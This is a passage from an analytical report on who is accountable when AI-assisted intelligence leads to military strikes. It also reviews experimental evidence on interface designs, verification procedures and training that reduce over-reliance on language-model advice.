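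The rule also does harm if it holds only the officer on the spot accountable. Filler warns of "moral car washing", in which senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control, and accountability falls on the people below them. But the leaders chose the system, the deadlines and the number of reviewers.

### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became a popular demand in the debate on autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two necessary conditions, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions.

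Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition tracking. The system, including the people and interfaces around it, must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people it serves. The test is whether its output would change if the facts were different. For example, it should correctly show whether children are at the target, both when they are and when they are not. They describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An old entry on a target list has the same defect, because it reads the same whether the building is now a barracks or a school.

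The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a system's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Even if they all mean well, none of them meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap.

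Tracing responsibility can lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but was able to decide not to drink. Similarly, a commander with 20 seconds to approve a system's recommendation may have no real control at that point, but may have accepted the system a month earlier without asking how it fails. Designers have a matching duty to make sure that question can be answered.

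Neither condition guarantees good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both and is still guilty. The tracing condition also seems too easy to satisfy where a system only gives advice. One conscientious engineer at the supplier could meet its literal terms even if everyone at headquarters misunderstood the system. The condition would be more useful if the person who approves the decision, or someone close enough to stop it, had to have this understanding.

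### What the law requires

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to take care to limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. These duties apply whether a scout or an AI system suggested the target. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

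The word "feasible" leaves room for interpretation. Lawyers generally judge commanders on the information that was reasonably available to them at the time. This principle goes back to the trial of General Lothar Rendulic, who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg found that he had honestly judged the destruction necessary and acquitted him on that charge. It is still unclear how much a soldier must check information that comes from AI. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, Australia's main doctrines on targeting and the law of armed conflict don't specify this.

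Command responsibility is a separate rule. Article 87 of the protocol requires commanders to prevent and report breaches by their troops and to make sure the troops know their obligations. Under article 86, superiors may be liable if they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they didn't do what they feasibly could to stop it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies to a military commander who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of crimes by subordinates and failed to take reasonable measures against them.

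Article 28 makes commanders answer for crimes that their forces commit. Its "should have known" test therefore doesn't cover careless reliance on AI unless a subordinate has committed a crime. Software can't commit a crime, and an analyst who honestly passes on a false report usually hasn't committed a war crime either.

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, would close part of the gap with a presumption that shifts the burden of producing evidence to people with superior responsibility. They are better placed than a prosecutor to show how an opaque system came to be used. But the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof, so the court probably couldn't adopt the idea without an amendment. Human targeting mistakes also leave an accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply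 to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, concedes this but argues that we shouldn't accept the gap as inevitable.

American policy is more specific about weapons than about advice. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't cover a chatbot that drafts an intelligence report, even if the report leads to a strike, because the chatbot isn't a weapon. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI do cover advice. Under them, personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but the principles don't specify which personnel.

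*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) questions the assumption that decision-support systems are benign because they only assist. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software-driven kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring some advice under the directive.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, and Military Times still cited the 2023 version in its report on a congressional hearing that month.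 The House and the Senate have also drafted rules on military AI, and the Senate's are more detailed, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support. It calls for a responsible human chain of command, and for training to help the people who use or approve military AI avoid automation bias. It isn't binding. Nearly 60 states have signed it, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni.

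The European Union's AI Act is binding and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of this bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The requirement covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

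### Lawyers who cited cases that didn't exist

Courts have already decided many simple cases of this kind, because lawyers keep filing citations that a chatbot made up. The French researcher Damien Charlotin, who maintains a public database of these decisions, had counted more than 500 by late 2025, and the number has certainly grown since.

In September 2025 a California appeal court fined the lawyer Amir Mostafavi $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. He had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors, but hadn't read it again before filing. The court said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, wherever it comes from. It also refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

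An Alabama case from July 2025, *Johnson v. Dunn*, is closer to the military problem because several people handled the text. One lawyer used ChatGPT to add citations to a colleague's draft and didn't check them. The colleague signed the filing without checking them, and a senior partner whose name was also on it hadn't reviewed it. The judge reprimanded all three and removed them from the case, although only one of them had used AI. She didn't punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers about the risk and required approval for such use.

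The judge could apply this strict rule fairly because anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, and every lawyer knows that signing a filing means vouching for it. A commander who reads that a warehouse contains missiles has no similar database for checking the claim.

### A strike on a report of undisclosed origin

Suppose an analyst has 20 minutes to report on a warehouse at the edge of a town. She asks a chatbot, which finds an intercepted message about a missile workshop and a lease with a similar name on it, and wrongly connects the two. She has the chatbot write this up as a standard report, which states with "high confidence" that the warehouse is the workshop. The template has no field for the use of AI. The commander reads the report, consults a legal adviser, chooses a night attack to spare the neighbours, and approves it. The building is a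 bakery, and the strike kills eleven people on the night shift.

| | What they knew | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | A chatbot had connected the message to the warehouse, and nobody had checked the connection | Opening both sources, disclosing the AI's role, lowering the stated confidence, asking for more time |
| Commander | A trained analyst had apparently reached a confident conclusion | Asking what the conclusion rested on, having a drone watch the building, refusing |
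| Institution | Chatbots make things up, and analysts use them under pressure | The template, the rules on checking, deadlines, staffing, training |
| Supplier | How often the model fails in tests, but nothing about this warehouse | The model, its warnings, how clearly it separates sources from inferences |

The analyst knew the most about this particular report. Her worst failing was writing "high confidence" when nobody had done the work that the phrase implies to readers. Neglect of duty is punishable under American military law, but a prosecutor would have to show what her duty was, which is hard because there is no single set of rules for checking AI-generated information. If her superiors gave her the tool, the deadline and a form with nowhere to mention AI, punishing her alone would make her a moral crumple zone, though she would still deserve some of the blame.

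The commander couldn't allow for a risk that nobody had mentioned, so he probably lacked the intent to attack civilians that the relevant war crime requires. That doesn't clear him under article 57. He had a single report about an ordinary building and no reason to hurry. One night of drone surveillance would probably have shown bakers arriving for work. Filler says that trusting an algorithm without question is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. This report needed checking no matter who had written it.

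Small changes to the story would alter the judgement. If missiles were about to leave the warehouse, there would be no time for a night of watching. If the commander had heard the week before that unlabelled AI reports were in circulation, he should have asked whether this was one of them. If he had set the 20-minute deadline himself, part of the analyst's fault would be his.

A similar strike happened without a chatbot in October 2015, when an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military found that the crew had mistaken the hospital for another building. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had meant to strike a hospital. The charity asked for an independent investigation but never got one. An inquiry into the bakery strike might well end the same way.

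Most of the responsibility for the bakery should lie with the institution, which knew the general risk and could easily have reduced it. It may be hard to find one official there who both understood the chatbot's limits and accepted responsibility for its use, which is what the tracing condition is meant to prevent. Under article 91 of the protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, so the bakers' families could still be compensated even if no individual is guilty. They would first have to learn what happened. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law doesn't currently require.

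The supplier's share of responsibility depends on what it told the buyer. It has a fair defence if it disclosed how often its model joins unrelated documents, but not if its sales staff promised "verified intelligence". Holding the supplier liable in court would be difficult. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988, American contractors have had a defence against claims over faulty military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This defence may not fit a general-purpose chatbot well, since the government didn't specify its design, but foreign victims of a wartime strike would face other obstacles in American courts.

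### Recording the reasons

The inquiry would be easier if the commander had written down why he believed the report. One proposal, which SoftwareSeni attributes to Eli Talbert, would require a one-sentence rationale before approval. An essay in Responsible Statecraft makes a legal argument that supports this idea. The laws of armed conflict assume that a person who attacks a target can state the facts that made it seem lawful, so someone who can't write the rationale probably shouldn't approve the strike.

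Approvers should record a reason whether they accept or reject the advice. If only rejections need a reason, accepting is quicker, which encourages automation bias. Requiring reasons only for acceptances makes it easier for busy people to refuse, so false overrides will increase. An institution with both kinds of record can later compare them with the outcomes and learn which reasons were good.

Some evidence suggests that having to justify a decision helps. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told students they would have to justify their performance on a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. But these students expected to explain themselves to a person, and an officer who types a justification into a box that nobody reads may not take the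 same care.

The record can easily become a formality. Writing reasons for 300 recommendations takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each, and a tired officer will soon paste "consistent with system assessment" into all of them. An officer can also have a language model write a plausible reason for any decision, but the file then contains the model's explanation for the officer's agreement instead of the officer's own. Such a record is worse than none, because an investigator may take it as proof that somebody thought about the decision.

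It can also make it easier to blame the approver for failures they had little control over. Filler distinguishes accountability from traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output. He is right that good logs can make accountability clearer, but a log that covers only the last person in the chain will mostly produce evidence against that person. The log should also show what the approver could see, how long they had, whether anyone had disclosed the use of AI, and who set those conditions.

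An institution can limit the work by asking for reasons only on decisions that could do serious harm, and by having someone read a random sample and question the people who wrote them. A reason is most telling when it includes a fact that wasn't in the system's own answer. "Accepted: the engineers' survey of 3 May gives 70 tonnes for this bridge, and the river hasn't flooded since" shows that the officer opened the survey. It also gives a later investigator specific claims to check, which could prove her wrong.

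## Which designs and staff procedures keep the user judging?

An officer usually records her reasons after reading the system's answer, so they may come from that answer. Designers can change what she sees before she decides, and a headquarters can change who else looks at the evidence. In experiments, the more successful designs cut the acceptance of wrong answers by about 10 to 16 percentage points, but people still accepted a great many. Some of these designs probably also made people reject more right answers. The case for staff procedures such as separate verification and assigned dissent rests mostly on reasoning, because there seem to be no published trials of them with language models.

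### Answering first, waiting, or asking

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface or procedure that makes the user think before accepting advice. Doctors used such steps, including checklists and required pauses to rule out another diagnosis, long before they had AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such steps with AI advice on 199 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

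Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove three times out of four. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested removing the next highest.

One forcing design made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's, then let them change it. Another made them wait 30 seconds while they were told that the AI was processing the image. The third hid the suggestion until they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. The figures below are for the choice of ingredient to remove.

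| | No AI (%) | Suggestion shown at once (%) | Forcing designs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, but people who used them did much worse on the same questions than people with no AI. For the complete answer (what to remove and what to replace it with), acceptance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which could be due to chance. None of the three forcing designs was reliably better than the others.

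Accuracy over all questions barely changed, which suggests that people also rejected more right suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the other three-quarters was roughly

$$\frac{0.56-0.25\times0.08}{0.75}=0.72\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.57-0.25\times0.27}{0.75}=0.67$$

for the ordinary and the forcing designs respectively. A five-point drop could easily be chance. If it was real, forcing gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost five where it was right, so it would lower accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 79 per cent of the time. It could still be worthwhile where wrong acceptances do more harm than false overrides.

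Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their direct comparison supports this only weakly. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91. Both differences could be due to chance, though people did find the forcing designs clearly more complex. The other evidence is correlational. People who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong, which could mean that effective designs annoy people, or simply that trusting people follow more bad advice.

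They also concluded that forcing is more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thought than to people who don't. This was true of the complete answer, but both groups improved about equally at choosing what to remove.

### Forcing with language models

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The paper also notes that researchers have mostly tested forcing on single decisions and apparently never as a defence against manipulation over a long conversation.

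In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), all 400 participants answered on their own, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right about half the time. On questions from the American law-school admission test, accuracy rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Always choosing correctly between their own answer and the model's would have raised it to 62 per cent. No group saw the advice straight away, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped, but it shows that people who answer first still choose badly afterwards.

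Answering before consulting the model also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could use a language model during a task that required them to reason from several documents. Those who worked alone first did better when they had enough time, but those who had the model from the start did better when they had too little. When people had the model early, they came up with fewer distinct arguments and returned to the documents less. An officer with an afternoon should probably sketch her own answer before asking the model, but if she has ten minutes, doing so may leave her with half an answer and no time to check the model's.

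Forcing questions are another option when the output is too long for the user to guess in advance. Many systems now show the user a plan of the steps they will take. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts by GPT-4o for jobs such as tidying up council minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, either a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to pick out the assumptions behind each step, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

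People who looked for assumptions revised their first opinion of the draft more often than people who got no questions. Ghosh and colleagues report that looking for assumptions also reduced over-reliance the most and didn't add to the workload. However, over-reliance differed significantly only between the people who looked for assumptions and those who answered the "what if" questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that either exercise reduces over-reliance compared with no exercise. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit.

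The design has a weakness that a staff could easily reproduce. GPT-4o wrote the questions about assumptions from the steps of its own plan, so if it left out a step, no question covered that step.

### Stating how sure the system is

A system can display its uncertainty as a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or coloured words, so that users can check doubtful answers and save time on the others. This works only if the stated confidence matches how often the system is right, but people respond to the stated confidence even when it doesn't.

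In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people acted as fact-checkers. Each saw eight claims, with an AI's verdict of true or false and its percentage certainty, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. Participants still used more of the high-certainty verdicts (63 per cent) than of the low-certainty ones (47 per cent).

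*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three displays. One highlighted in red or pink the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, and another added a fixed reminder to verify the information. The third showed the reasoning without the final answer, so people had to take the last step themselves. None of the three significantly improved accuracy. On the law questions, only the fixed reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. According to Palod and colleagues, the experiment reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance, which implies that people also rejected more good advice.

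The reminder is the easiest of these remedies to add, since it is only one line of text. But each participant answered only four questions, too few to show whether it keeps working over long use. The researchers expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes, as a staff officer probably would after reading "remember to verify this information" 500 times.

### Showing the evidence

Links to sources give a user something to check. The best experiment on them is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional model that was right half the time. They chose questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot test, which explains why participants who saw only the model's answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones.

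| What participants saw | Followed right answers (%) | Followed wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Answer with explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Answer with sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Answer with explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Adding sources to the bare answer cut users' acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points. It also seems to have reduced how often users overrode right answers, from about 33 to 27 per cent. The second change, taken alone, could be due to chance, but sources clearly affected acceptance of right and wrong answers differently. No other remedy in this section has comparable evidence that it reduces both errors.

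But commercial assistants usually show an explanation as well as sources. When people saw both, they followed 76.9 per cent of wrong answers, hardly fewer than when they saw neither. A designer who wants users to check answers could show the sources first and keep the explanation behind a button.

Each participant saw links to sources on four questions, but 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. Most people who clicked therefore gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were relevant and generally accurate. Sources also made people more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones. They added only about 11 seconds when the AI's answer was right and 30 when it was wrong.

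Warren and colleagues got people to read much more than they do with links by putting the evidence itself in the window. Each claim came with two documents that opened with a click, and 64 per cent of participants opened both for every claim. Only three opened none. However, the task also made checking the obvious thing to do.

Participants used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. We can't say how much of this was due to the documents, because everyone had them. They sent the other 27 per cent of right verdicts for more research instead of declaring them false, so these weren't quite false overrides. In an office, the extra research would take somebody's time, but it wouldn't lead directly to a wrong decision.

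The researchers had hidden who wrote the documents, and the fact-checkers also disliked not knowing. Some judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics. That test would be unreliable with a language model, which can produce a precise figure for any claim.

### Varied explanations and visible contradictions

Warren and colleagues gave one group explanations that justified the verdict. A second group got explanations of where the evidence agreed or conflicted and how this affected the AI's certainty, and a third group got neither.

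| Explanation | Used right verdicts (%) | Used wrong verdicts (%) | Opened all the evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76 | 39 | 57 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71 | 32 | 55 |
| None | 73 | 36 | 83 |

The differences in how people used the verdicts could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that either explanation affected wrong acceptances or false overrides. But people given no explanation were much more likely to open everything. An explanation seems to have replaced some of the reading, which did no detectable harm here because the evidence was one click away.

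In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints this study, Sun (2026) argues that no single form of explanation suits every task. Highlighted words, prose reasons and step-by-step reasoning have different limitations, and a clear, persuasive explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. This is a good reason to offer more than one kind of explanation, but the study doesn't show that variety helps, because each fact-checker saw only one kind.

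Palod and colleagues tested showing people arguments for and against an AI's answer. People who read both sides judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 53.8 per cent for those who saw only the answer. People who saw the model's reasoning trace did equally well overall, but only those who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers. The trial's groups were small, but the results suggest that two-sided arguments are the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does the most harm.

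Contradictions inside an answer also make people warier of it. One of Theta's explanations in the study by Kim and colleagues included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants followed wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong answers had explanations with a contradiction, so part of the difference may come from the questions. No right answer had one, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also lead people to override right answers.

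Software can put the same question to a model several times and show the user where the answers differ. If three runs give a bridge's weight limit as 70 tonnes and two give 40, the user knows to look it up. If all five give 70, the user has learned much less, because the model may have made the same mistake each time.

### Watching how people work

Most remedies interrupt everybody, including people who were going to check anyway. Software could instead interrupt only when a user shows signs of over-reliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people, mostly university students, as they solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors.

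People who let few of the errors into their final work tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit the text they had pasted. Those who let in many errors skipped the reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's replies. Some of them hesitated over a false statement, questioned the chatbot about it and then accepted it anyway.

The researchers present this as a first step towards live detection. They didn't test an alert, so nobody knows whether one would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers. They also measured only how many errors people accepted, so someone who rejected every answer would have scored perfectly. The patterns may not apply to experienced staff, who have good reason to paste in a standard paragraph without reading it.

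False alarms would be a problem even for a fairly good detector. Suppose one acceptance in ten is careless, and the software flags 80 per cent of careless acceptances and 20 per cent of careful ones. Out of 100 acceptances, it would flag 8 careless ones and 18 careful ones, so more than two-thirds of its interruptions would be mistaken. Staff would also know that the software was recording them, and could learn to scroll slowly to avoid being flagged. The software would probably be more useful for finding which forms and deadlines produce careless work than for policing individuals.

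### Why a second copy of the model is a weak check

When people doubt an answer, the easiest response is to ask again. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then repeat the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people ended with the same answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. ChatGPT had usually been right the first time, so there was little to correct, but people became more confident without becoming noticeably more accurate.

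A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the conversation, looks more like an independent reviewer. How much it adds depends on whether it misses the same errors. Suppose each of two checks misses a share *m* of errors, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if knowing that one check missed an error says nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The share that gets past both is

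$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+r\,m(1-m).$$

The first term is the chance that both checks miss an error if their misses are unrelated, and the second is the extra chance from their shared blind spots. If each check misses 10 per cent of errors, the total is 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

| Correlation *r* | Errors that get past both checks (%) | Caught by the second check, of every 100 the first missed |
|---|---|---|
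| 0 | 1.0 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 9 |

Two copies of one model have the same weights and were trained on the same text. If both receive the same documents, they are likely to make the same mistakes, such as confusing two bridges. The second copy can still catch errors caused by randomness in how the first generated its answer. A model from another company should catch more errors, but perhaps not many more. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025, and on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A California lawyer ran ChatGPT's text through other AI tools and still filed 21 fabricated quotations.

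A checker that misses more errors can therefore be more useful than one that misses fewer. If the model's first check misses 10 per cent of errors, adding a clerk who misses 40 per cent for unrelated reasons leaves 4 per cent undetected (0.1 × 0.4). Adding a second copy of the model, which also misses 10 per cent, leaves 5.5 per cent undetected if the correlation between the two copies' misses (*r*) is 0.5.

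An organisation can estimate *r* for its own checks by planting errors. If it plants 200 and each of two checks misses 20, including 11 that both miss, then 5.5 per cent of the planted errors get past both checks and *r* is 0.5.

Adding checks also means that more right answers are blocked, if any one check can block an answer. Two independent checks that each block 5 per cent of right answers will together block 9.75 per cent of them. It is better for an objection to have somebody check the source than to reject the answer outright.

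### A verifier who reads the sources first

The clerk's errors are independent of the model's only if she works from something other than the model's text. In separate verification, a second person gets the original question and the raw sources and writes a short answer before seeing the AI's summary. If the two answers differ, both people go back to the documents. This splits the answer-first design between two people, so the person under pressure to finish the report isn't also responsible for doubting it.

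Some of the experiments support parts of this procedure. Warren and colleagues' fact-checkers read more of the evidence when they had no explanation to read instead. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people who saw an AI's evidence without its verdict raised accuracy above the AI's own. But the fact-checkers were paid online participants with two short documents per claim, whereas a verifier on a real staff may have 40 long ones.

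A useful rule would require the verifier to consult at least one source the system didn't supply. If she opens only the documents the model retrieved, she will see a genuine survey with a limit of 70 tonnes and agree with it. She will discover that there is a second bridge with a similar name only if she looks at the map herself.

This checking uses up much of the time that AI saves. If a tool cuts a report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds and a verifier then spends ten minutes on it, the saving falls from 18.5 minutes to 8.5. That would be wasteful for a routine summary but justified for a report that could send a boarding party onto a Chinese ship. The verifier can also be wrong, and may reject a sound inference if she knows little about ships' manifests. The procedure therefore needs a verifier who can read the sources, not just one who is free.

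### Labels that survive retyping

A verifier can start only if she can find the sources, and a commander will ask for a verifier only if he can see that a claim needs checking. The report on the Chinese ship looked like any other report. An "AI-assisted" label at the top would have helped, but somebody could have dropped it by copying a paragraph into a slide, and it wouldn't have shown which statement to doubt.

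Labels work better if they belong to single claims and sit in the sentence itself. The invented version of the ship report, in which a model connects a pump to a buyer, might read:

- The manifest lists six pumps (manifest, page 3).
- A buyer linked to a weapons laboratory has ordered pumps (intercept, 4 April).
- The pumps on board are for that buyer (model's inference; no document).

The third line matters most, and a reader can see at once from its label that only the model supports it. Anyone who shortens the report must keep that label with the claim, and readers should treat an unlabelled claim as unsourced. An entry on a target list also needs the date when somebody last confirmed it. Labels make reports longer, so a staff might label only the claims on which a decision depends.

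A label can mislead too. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system. A bare "AI" label may therefore make commanders doubt correct reports as well as wrong ones, which would add false overrides. As more staff use AI to correct spelling or change the format, the label would also end up on nearly every document and lose its meaning, like the fixed reminder. Recording what the model did and who checked it is more informative, for example "model matched survey to bridge; Captain Reyes confirmed on the map, 3 May".

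### Assigned dissent and compulsory delay

An assigned dissenter's job is to argue that the answer is wrong. In the War College game, Donovan's plan ignored limits on resources, and the players needed about 30 minutes to see that it wouldn't work. Someone assigned only to look for shortages might have noticed much sooner. The role also gives a junior officer permission to contradict a colonel or an AI system the colonel favours.

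Assigning someone to dissent works less well once it becomes routine. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed led others to think of more and better solutions than someone playing devil's advocate. Israeli military intelligence has kept a devil's advocate unit since it failed to foresee the 1973 war, but the Hamas attack of October 2023 still surprised it. Rotating the job and giving the dissenter access to the raw sources should help, because some of the objections will then be real. If the dissenter asks the same model for objections, the errors become correlated again.

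Dissent can also increase false overrides, because a good debater can make a sound plan look doubtful. The dissenter should therefore have to name something people can check, such as the fuel state or the date of an image, and the commander should decide only after someone has checked it.

A minimum review time is a longer version of the 30-second wait in the meal experiment. It makes most sense for acts that nobody can undo, such as bombing a building. Sending a drone to look at the building needs no delay. The participants in that experiment thought the AI was still working, but an officer who knows that the timer is artificial may spend the 15 minutes on something else. The rule should therefore also require specific checks in that time, such as opening the source and comparing the target with a recent image.

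The delay also limits how many strikes a headquarters can approve. If one reviewer must spend 15 minutes on each strike, 1,000 strikes in a day take 250 reviewer-hours, which requires at least 11 reviewers on duty around the clock. A commander with only four on duty must strike fewer targets, find more reviewers, or openly give up the rule.

Some decisions can't wait. A missile may be minutes from a ship, or a fleeing target may be gone in 15 minutes. Commanders therefore need the power to waive the minimum delay, and a headquarters should count how often they use it. If they waive it every day, the delay is too long or the unit has too few reviewers.

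## Which training preserves independent judgement?

An officer who has a minimum review time of 15 minutes still has to use it well. She needs to know how the system tends to fail, check its answers habitually, be able to do the work herself, and be willing to contradict a colonel who likes the answer. Training can target any of these, but improving one may not improve the others.

Letting people experience a system's failures has the best experimental support, though what they learn seems to apply mainly to the kind of failure they saw. Short courses on how AI works have had mixed results, and one made students reject more right answers without clearly helping them catch wrong ones. No published trial appears to show that any training still helps people catch a language model's errors months later.

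### Teaching people how models fail

AI literacy courses explain how language models produce text, why they make things up and how to use them sensibly. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a very short course on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half, chosen at random, read a text covering these topics, with screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes. The others read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

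| | Read the course text (%) | Read the introduction only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7 | 55.9 |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8 | 19.1 |

The fall in wrong acceptances could easily have been chance, but the rise in false overrides probably wasn't. Over all eight puzzles, students who had read the course text chose wrongly about 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 38 per cent for the others. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so the extra time may reflect doubt more than successful checking.

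The study had only 36 students, and four minutes of reading is much less than a course. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error, so training doesn't inevitably increase false overrides.

A longer workshop with practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15 on how models work and fail. The pupils predicted whether a prompt would work, judged the answer and tried again. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed.

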